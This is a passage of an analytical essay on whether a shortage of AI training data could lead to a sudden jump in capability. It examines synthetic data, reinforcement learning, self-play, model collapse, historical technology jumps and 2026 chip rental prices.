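The last two losses are extrapolations to infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five 1.4-billion-parameter models and reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. If each model made 16 passes over the text, following their rule of thumb, the ensemble used roughly 10,000 times the compute of a balanced single pass. Such methods let developers partly substitute surplus chips for text. If the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving covers a little over two years of growth.

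The saving may not be as large for a frontier model. Kim and colleagues tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what large developers use, but their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows. They had similar success with mathematical text, where eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, together answered 40.6 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on 73 billion.

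Research on the shortage of training data has grown quickly. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when data is limited, language models that learn by restoring damaged text outperform the usual ones that predict the next token. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that developers should buy less text and make more passes over it as its price rises. If developers adopt these methods one at a time, the shortage will ease gradually, and a later source of new data will produce a smaller jump in capability.

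### Rewriting text and learning from stronger models

A model can also produce new text from old, most simply by rewriting web pages in a clearer style or turning them into questions and answers. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) mentions this as an alternative to repeating the same data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared the two in its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9 percent for a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions.

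Rewriting training text works because a model learns a fact more reliably when the fact appears in several wordings. But rewriting can't add facts that were in neither the original text nor the rewriting model. It is therefore a better form of repetition, and its benefits should run out as those of repetition do.

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) is trained on text from a stronger one (the teacher). This helps developers who are behind, but the developer of the best model has no stronger teacher. Kim and colleagues found a partial way around this. They used an ensemble of eight models as the teacher and trained a single model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, on its output together with the original text. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. Even a student trained on the output of one model of its own size did better than its teacher, apparently because the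 two models together act somewhat like an ensemble. The gain was limited, and they didn't show that a developer could repeat the procedure indefinitely.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can produce data that is better than the model's usual output, because training strengthens only the attempts that succeed. Developers need problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out solutions.

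The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear test of this method in January 2025, in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The company started with a model that had learned to predict text but had seen no worked examples of the desired kind of reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. On the AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also learned to write much longer solutions and to recheck its own steps. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some readable examples when it trained the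 finished product.

The method still depended on earlier training with human text, since an untrained model would almost never solve a competition problem by chance. In a DeepSeek experiment, a smaller base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 percent on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 percent after training instead on solutions written by DeepSeek's stronger model.

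### Self-play

In self-play, a system also produces its own problems, usually by competing against itself. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from games between people. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves, and improved in a cycle:

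1. A neural network looks at the board and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. The program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 simulated continuations before it moves. This search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the actual winner.
4. The improved network guides the next games, so the search becomes stronger too.

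After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. Human games had helped earlier programs get started, but imitating them led to weaker play than learning from the outcomes of the program's own games.

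Go is ideal for generating training data because the rules decide who wins and a computer can play millions of games. Language has no comparable rules for judging generated text. *The Data Wall is Important*, a forum post, points out that a language model's equivalent of winning is correctly predicting what a person wrote next. If a model overestimated how often people use an odd phrase, it would use the phrase too often in its own text, and a later model trained on that text would learn the mistake.

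Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied self-play to language models through coding tasks. One model both invents the tasks and solves them. A task may be to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is correct. The model gets the largest reward for inventing tasks that it solves only occasionally, and no reward for tasks that it always or never solves, so the tasks become harder as it improves.

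In *Absolute Zero*, the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and coding tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. Mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points and coding scores by 5.0, although all the practice tasks were code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points at 14 billion. The name *Absolute Zero* refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from trillions of tokens, most of them presumably written by people.

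### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Errors may build up when models learn from text that other models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the variety of the original articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

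When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare topics disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a topic, a random sample of a thousand sentences will leave it out about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample that omits the topic may never produce it, and later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away the old text each time. They compared two policies, one that replaces all the data in every generation and one that adds new data to the existing collection. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the error exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the output of generation i is only 1/i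 of the collection, so its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/i². The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64,

times the error of the first generation. After ten generations, replacement multiplies the error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with language models and with models that generate images and molecules.

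Accumulation prevents collapse, but that doesn't show that synthetic data can replace missing human text. Preventing collapse only keeps a model as good as it was, so it doesn't produce a sudden gain. Kim and colleagues also note that the comparison between the two policies didn't control for the amount of data or compute, since the accumulating models trained on ever larger datasets. Their own student models improved when trained on a mix of real and synthetic text.

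A checker changes the situation more fundamentally because it adds information that the model didn't have. When a program marks mathematical answers and training keeps only the correct ones, the model learns from each round which of its attempts were right. The experiments on model collapse had no such step, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked reliably. A developer could still lose variety, though, by training on the same kind of solution too often.

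### The rise in capability in 2024

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full model in December. Between June and December of that year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130.0 to 142.7.

How large the gain looks depends on the trend it is compared with. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a pace of about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points.

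| Old rate used for comparison | Years of progress in the half-year | Lead over that trend |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, the trend since April 2024 | 0.8 | 4 months |
| 8 points a year, the trend before April 2024 | 1.6 | 13 months |
| 3.4 points a year, from GPT-4 to June 2024 | 3.8 | 3.3 years |

The last comparison is the least reliable. GPT-4 scored 125.8 when it appeared in March 2023, which put it unusually far ahead, so progress over the next 15 months looks slow. From GPT-4 to o1, the index rose by almost 10 points a year. The second row is the fairest measure of a jump, because the rate since April 2024 includes the jump itself. By that measure, the field moved about a year ahead of its earlier trend.

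It is less clear that a shortage of data had been holding models back. The largest training sets known in 2024 held about 10 to 15 trillion tokens, a small part of the estimated stock, so web text as a whole had not run out. But text showing false starts and corrections may have been scarce, because people usually publish only their finished solutions. A model can't easily learn to recover from mistakes that it never sees. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model supports this view, since training on solutions written by a stronger model raised its score far above what reinforcement learning alone had achieved.

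The problems already existed, however. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published 12,500 competition mathematics problems with full solutions. Developers also had the chips, but they lacked a training procedure that worked reliably on a sufficiently capable model. They were therefore missing an algorithm rather than data. Once they had the procedure, it produced the written reasoning that the web lacked.

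Some of the gain also came from using more compute to answer each question. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem, 83 percent when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93 percent when a scoring system chose among 1,000 answers. The increase from 74 to 93 percent came from using more compute with the same model. o1's single attempts also used more compute than GPT-4o's, because o1 wrote out its reasoning before answering.

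*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found evidence that models already had much of this ability before reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. If this also holds for the leading models, their pretraining had built up an overhang of unused ability.

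The events of 2024 therefore fit the general argument for jumps better than they fit the data-wall explanation. A new method drew on existing chips and on abilities that earlier training had left untapped, and capability rose quickly. The method also produced data, but there is no good evidence that the supply of ordinary text had been the binding constraint.

### Whether text is scarce in 2026

Elon Musk claimed in January 2025 that AI models had exhausted human-made data (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). In *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, OpenMined disputes this claim and a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined points out that nearly all the models in question learned from the public web, which is only part of the data that exists.

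Lovelace and colleagues state flatly that data is now the bottleneck. Their evidence is that developers filter web text aggressively, use their best sources several times, and finish training on small specialised collections. These practices suggest that good text is scarce even though raw text is plentiful. They don't show that more good text would improve models more than additional chips would, since a developer with no shortage would still prefer better text.

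*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes the field as only now entering a period in which data limits training. Like most work on the subject, it creates the shortage artificially, using a collection of 100 million tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise assumes a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. These studies show what would happen under scarcity, and there are enough of them to show that researchers expect it, but they cannot establish whether the leading developers have reached it. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides of that question and do not settle it.

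The index of capabilities doesn't show whether text has become the binding constraint either. If text had become binding and nothing had replaced it, progress should have slowed, but the index has kept rising at 14 or 15 points a year. Either text is still sufficient, or synthetic data and reinforcement learning have made up for the shortage as it developed. Synthetic data is no longer a fringe idea. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher who specialises in the subject, covers ways for models to multiply existing data and to produce examples of code and reasoning. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how much of each new model's training data is synthetic and how often developers repeat their human-written text.

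### Tasks without a checker

Self-generated data works best where a program can check answers quickly and with little computation. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that its success in mathematics, programming and games might not carry over to ordinary language, which is harder to verify. No program can reliably tell whether a legal strategy is wise, a history book is fair, or a research question is worth asking. Other tasks can be tested, but too slowly. A drug trial may last for years, so a model can't learn from millions of them.

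Developers can use another model as the judge, which can score any task. But the judge may miss the same errors the first model makes, and training will reward whatever the judge scores highly, including confident or flattering mistakes. People can judge more reliably in some fields, but paying experts to do so brings back the shortage of human work that synthetic data was meant to end.

Practice on checkable tasks may also help with other kinds of task. In *Absolute Zero*, coding exercises improved performance in mathematics, which shows that some skill carries over, but mathematics and code are closely related and both have definite answers. A gain in writing or strategic judgement from the same exercises would be much stronger evidence.

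If the data-wall scenario does lead to a large jump, it will most likely be in fields without a checker. Useful training data in those fields may be scarce for every developer, so companies could not fix the shortage by trading data. Meanwhile, developers would keep accumulating chips for other purposes, and they could later use those chips to generate such data and train models on it. A reliable general method of judging open-ended work would let them do this in many fields within a short time. If judges instead improved a little with each generation of models, developers would extend reinforcement learning to one kind of task after another, and the gain would be more gradual.

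## Past cases in which one missing input arrived

Histories of technology often describe a breakthrough as the arrival of the last missing piece. Such a case supports the argument for jumps only if a single input was scarce while the others were in excess, and the shortage ended because more of that input arrived or a new method needed less of it. The result must also have been ahead of the earlier trend by an estimable number of years.

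### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest using 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses about each test image and failed if none was right. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with a neural network now called AlexNet. The table gives the winning error rates, most of which appear in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

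| Year | Winner's error | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 36% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 21% |

Two of AlexNet's inputs, its design and its chips, had been available for years, so neither was the binding constraint. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, and researchers had developed that design in the 1980s. The team trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, which factories were producing by the million.

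The labelled images were the newest ingredient, but they did not lower the error rate much by themselves. Teams in the 2010 and 2011 contests had about as many training images as AlexNet's team, and the winning error fell by only 2.4 percentage points between those years. As with the reasoning models of 2024, the last input to arrive was a working method. Someone still had to write software that could train a large network on graphics chips and find ways to stop the network from memorising its training images.

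AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's result came about three years early. The error fell by 9.4 points that year, which equals 3.9 years of progress at the old rate of 2.4 points a year. Equal drops in error probably get harder as the error approaches zero, and allowing for this raises the estimate to four years using the logarithm of the error, or six using its reciprocal.

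All three figures depend on an old rate calculated from just two contests. If the 2011 winner's error had been one point lower, the jump in the raw error would shrink from three years to one and a half, and if it had been one point higher, the jump would grow to more than six. The organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012, although *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their own account, treats the results as comparable because the size of the task stayed the same.

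The later contests suggest that AlexNet was mainly the start of faster progress. The winning error fell by 36 percent in AlexNet's year and then by an average of 36 percent a year until 2014. Researchers took several years to exploit the slack, mostly by building deeper networks. If it had all become useful at once, progress would probably have slowed after a large initial gain.

### AlphaFold 2

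A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, according to how much of the chain a prediction places close to its true position.

On the hardest proteins, those unlike any with a known shape, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement.

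Biologists had built up the training data for their own research, and would have done so whether or not anyone could predict new structures. They had been depositing measured structures in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. That appears to have been more than the method needed, since OpenFold, an independent group's rebuild of the system, came close to full accuracy with about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the collection. Chips weren't scarce either, since DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on what it called a relatively modest amount of computing power.

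The missing input was an algorithm that combined several ideas. DeepMind replaced most of its 2018 design and found in its own tests that a variety of mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. Some of these adapted the transformer, which was introduced in 2017, so the surplus of known protein structures may have been unusable for most of the decades in which it accumulated.

The size of the jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. The best score rose by about 9.5 points a year from 2016 to 2018 and by 14 points a year from 2018 to 2020. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken three years instead of two, so it came only one year early. But DeepMind's first entry had already contributed much of the earlier gain. In the decade before 2016, scores on the hardest proteins had barely improved, and at that pace the four-year rise from 40 to 87 would have taken decades.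 Each contest also uses new proteins, which may be easier or harder than the last set. Scores did break with the old trend, but this took two contests, and other teams were improving with neural networks at the same time.

### The growth of AI computing since 2022

Second Thoughts describes a much broader overhang of factories, gaming chips, text and computerised office work. The essay compares it with the early 1990s, when computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place and the World Wide Web quickly became a household name. According to the essay, chip factories were used to new designs and surges in demand, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

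The thousandfold figure is probably several times too high. According to the same essay, capacity doubles every seven months, which would mean about 170-fold growth over the 52 months from January 2022 to May 2026. Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year gives about 180-fold. A thousandfold rise would have required a doubling about every five months.

Comparing all the chips sold so far with those sold in early 2022 gives a higher figure. Epoch AI's table begins with 46,554 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of that year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total above 15 million in January 2026. That is a 320-fold rise, which would have reached just under 500-fold by May if growth had continued at 3.3-fold a year. But this overstates the growth, because the starting figure covers only one type of Nvidia chip and leaves out everything sold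 before 2022. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begin in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for most other designers.

The 170-fold growth is evidence of a jump only if it was faster than before. Epoch AI's chip estimates don't show the trend before 2022, but they show a surge soon afterwards. By these estimates, quarterly sales rose about sixfold in a year, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year. A sixfold rise would take almost two years at that rate, so the surge put chip supply about a year ahead of where the slower growth would have.

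Training compute for frontier language models shows no such break. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Much of the surge therefore probably went to serving the new products and to additional developers.

The factories had less slack than the essay suggests. An AI chip needs an advanced processor, stacks of fast memory, and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output but over 90 percent of its advanced packaging and fast memory. Factories could divert processors from other products, but they had to build most of the capacity for the other two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* says all three have been in tight supply since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the first major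 bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025.

It is also hard to say which input was missing. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a capable language model, in 2020. In 2022, ChatGPT mostly added a convenient way to use such a model and proof that the public wanted one. Investors and chip buyers responded to that proof. The shortage here was of demand, and ending it brought in money that then took years to turn into chips.

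### Watt's steam engine and Wilkinson's boring machine

James Watt's steam engine is a well-documented case from outside computing. Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine, introduced in 1712, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke wasted a lot of coal because fresh steam had to reheat the cylinder. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and he patented the idea in 1769.

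Watt's design needed a more accurate cylinder than Newcomen's. Newcomen's builders sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water on top, but water would have cooled Watt's hot cylinder. His piston therefore had to fit closely, and for years nobody could make him a large cylinder that was round enough. A better condenser was of little use without a better cylinder, so the two were strong complements.

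The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon in 1774 and soon built one for engine cylinders. Its cutter sat on a heavy bar that ran through the cylinder and rested on supports at both ends, so the cutter no longer followed the irregularities of the casting. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote in 1776 that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. Watt's first commercial engines started work that year.

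Watt had by then had the condenser for about a decade, and there was already plenty of coal and many flooded mines whose owners wanted cheaper pumping. But Watt gained other inputs in the mid-1770s besides accurate boring. His first backer had gone bankrupt, and Boulton took over the backer's share, bringing money and skilled workmen. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, which made it worth investing in. If Wilkinson had built his boring machine in 1770, Watt might still have lacked the money to use it.

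Watt's engine did roughly twice as much work per bushel of coal as the best Newcomen engines, which the engineer John Smeaton had improved in the early 1770s. Figures for early engines vary, but efficiency seems to have risen two- to threefold in the sixty years before Watt. At that rate, another doubling would have taken about 40 to 60 years. The jump was the largest of the four cases, partly because the earlier trend was so slow. The effect on the economy was more gradual. Mine owners with cheap coal kept building Newcomen engines for decades, and Boulton and Watt had installed only about 500 of their engines by 1800.

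### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' survey of discontinuities (2019) gives some idea of how unusual such cases are. The group gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from the public and from its own reading, and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found at least one gain of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the trends, and at least one of more than a century's progress in 15.

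Many of those trends were too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events put progress more than a century ahead of a trend that was clear beforehand. Most of the suspected reasons in the table come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Suspected reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 | Unclear |
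| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
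| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 | New bridge theory and a valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | about 7,000 | New physics and heavy spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| New superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

Transatlantic flight is the closest match to the argument for jumps. Aircraft got faster every year from 1903, but range was the binding constraint, so the extra speed did nothing for Atlantic travel until they could fly the 1,600 miles across. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had been able to make the crossing, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, a modified bomber had enough range, and sixteen years of gains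 in speed became useful at once. The bomber was about four times as fast as the best liner.

Missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump. In both cases, however, the technology was improving fairly smoothly. The jump appeared in the record for crossing the Atlantic, a threshold effect like that of the 50-step task.

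Several of the other events had little to do with a missing input. Builders could probably have made something like the Paris Gun earlier, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, so nobody had wanted one. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and lost money for years.

Large jumps were also rarer in measures of overall performance. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Progress in computer chess, the survey's only AI trend besides image recognition, was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. This suggests that a broad index of AI capability should jump less than scores on individual tests.

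Big jumps seem to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. That rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. ImageNet fits the pattern, since the winning entry's error rate kept falling quickly after AlexNet.

### A search for overhangs in other technologies

Grace's survey covered jumps of any kind. In 2023 her colleague Heninger searched specifically for overhangs, to test the fear that pausing AI development would let hardware build up and lead to a burst of progress afterwards. He summarizes his answer as "no" in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*

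He looked through several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' case studies and a database of costs and production for many technologies. He wanted to find a clear trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because its inputs had kept improving.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during this time, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A car with a jet engine broke the record in 1963. Two years of very rapid gains followed, but the record did not quite return to its pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Few people cared about the record, and Heninger thinks someone might have used a jet engine sooner in a more important field.

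Heninger set aside pauses with technical causes because they are weak evidence about the effects of a ban, but one of them is among his most relevant cases for the broader argument. Most new generations of optical cable needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at the same time. It therefore came late, and it brought faster growth than the other transitions, enough to catch up with the old trend, as expected if the changes were complements. However, the delay was short enough that AI Impacts found no gain in optical fibre performance equal to more than ten years of progress.

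Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs after a ban are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors immediately and skilled people more slowly, and the skilled people may take years to come back. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will also improve more slowly during the ban.

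Prohibition would have been a natural test, but Heninger could not find usable cost data for American alcohol production before and after it. According to a reply in the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the United States Navy between the world wars may have followed a somewhat similar pattern, but the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics. Few technologies have been completely banned and then completely unbanned, so the lack of examples in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it might seem.

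### The objection that AI's hardware improves anyway

A reader of Heninger's article at AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by how much research is done on them, and this research stops during a pause. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

The land speed record supports part of this objection. Record-breaking cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving while nobody was setting records. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 also used inputs that other people had paid for, and most of the technologies Heninger examined may not have had such an input.

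Heninger notes, however, that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised ones. If all AI work stopped, chip companies would lose their best customers and probably slow down. The objection is stronger for a pause that stops only large training runs and lets developers keep buying chips to serve customers.

It also applies mainly to pauses. When developers lack data or an algorithm rather than permission, they can keep looking for a way around the shortage, and cheaper chips lower the cost of that search.

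### Famous successes as evidence

The four cases at the start of this section are well known because they succeeded, which makes jumps look more common than they are. Suppose 100 shortages end and a jump follows in ten cases. If historians write about nine of those ten cases but only three of the other ninety, then a jump follows in nine of the twelve cases they describe, or 75 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

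Even famous innovations do not always produce a jump. Grace found no jump in American syphilis deaths or cases when penicillin arrived, partly because earlier treatments had already made a big difference. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was at most 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it as after.

AI Impacts' survey has a similar bias, since the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are best read as a rough upper limit. Even in this sample, clear jumps of more than a century's progress made up an average of 14 percent of the progress in a trend. A survey with a lower threshold would find more jumps, and in AI a jump of only two or three years' progress could matter a lot.

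It is also easy to pick out a missing input in hindsight. If a success needed several inputs, one of them must have arrived last, even if they were substitutes or each had been steadily improving output. Complementarity has better support if output barely changed when the earlier inputs arrived. There is some evidence of this from ImageNet, where two contests with plenty of labelled images brought only modest progress, and more from Watt's decade of trouble with cylinders.

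A fairer test would start with shortages. Researchers could list the inputs that engineers in many fields complained of lacking in, say, 1990, find out when each became plentiful, and measure progress before and after. The list would include shortages that ended without anyone noticing, which histories of great inventions omit.

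## What prices and utilisation say about which input binds

The government of a poor country can list dozens of things its economy lacks, from roads to engineers, but it has the money and political support to fix only a few. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed in *Growth Diagnostics* that it should begin with the most binding constraint, the one whose easing would raise growth most. Their approach can also help compare the shortages AI developers face in late 2026.

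### Four tests for a binding constraint

Hausmann and colleagues give each distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a missing market, a multiplier λ, or shadow price, equal to the welfare gained by reducing that distortion slightly. Reducing one distortion also has side effects on other activities that may add to the gain or cancel it. Because these side effects are nearly impossible to predict, Hausmann and colleagues recommend starting with the distortion that has the largest λ.

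The largest distortion may have a small multiplier. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing would barely affect a country's growth if businesses saw few projects worth investing in.

Nobody can observe λ directly. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out how to build a persuasive diagnosis from indirect evidence. Economists who use the method look for four signs:

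1. The input has a high shadow price. If there is a market for it, it is usually expensive.
2. Output rises and falls with the supply of the input.
3. People go to trouble or expense to get round the shortage. Factories that run their own diesel generators suggest an unreliable power grid.
4. The businesses that survive need little of the scarce input, just as deserts have many camels and few hippopotamuses.

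Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, give an example that bears on the second sign. By 2005, average schooling in Ghana was not far below France's 1995 level, but Ghana's income per person had stagnated. This suggests that something other than schooling was holding the economy back. Santos and Hani add that one can judge a constraint only by comparing it with the others.

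That comparison is hard to make. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, argues that the method rarely gives clear priorities, because almost any shortage looks like a major constraint in some context. The same problem arises in AI, where cloud companies complain about electricity, start-ups about chips and recruiters about researchers.

### Chip rents in 2026

Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so the hourly rent is the closest thing to a market price for compute. Rents for old chips are especially informative. A new chip may cost more because it does more, but an H100 does the same work as when it was new and now competes with better chips, so its rent should fall.

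Chip rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than in January. The firm also compared rents with what straight-line depreciation would imply if a chip lost a sixth of its original value each year for six years. Every model it tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than this benchmark.

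Several companies publish indices of GPU rental prices. The figures below come secondhand from Asianet Newsable, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) and two Wall Street Journal articles that the Hindustan Times reprinted, *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* and *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, are newer than the H100 and H200.

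| Index | Chip and type of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100, one-year contract | Year to autumn 2026 | +60% |
| Silicon Data | H100, hourly rent | January to early August | Just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| Silicon Data | B200, hourly rent | January to early August | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn | Blackwell, spot price | Two months to April | $2.75 to $4.08 |
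| Ornn | H100, hourly rent | January to late October | +35% |
| Ornn | B200, hourly rent | January to late October | +120% |
| Ornn | H200, hourly rent | January to late October | +160% |

All the indices rose even though the supply of chips was growing quickly, so demand must have grown even faster.

Reported rents differ widely between indices. Early in the year a B200 cost nearly $5 an hour according to Silicon Data, while Ornn put a top Blackwell chip at $2.75. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74, while the median advertised rent in a sample of 36 listings was $3.53. Most deals are private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, a report on the commodity-price agency Platts, which began publishing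 daily chip rents on 4 December. Changes within one index are therefore more reliable than comparisons between indices.

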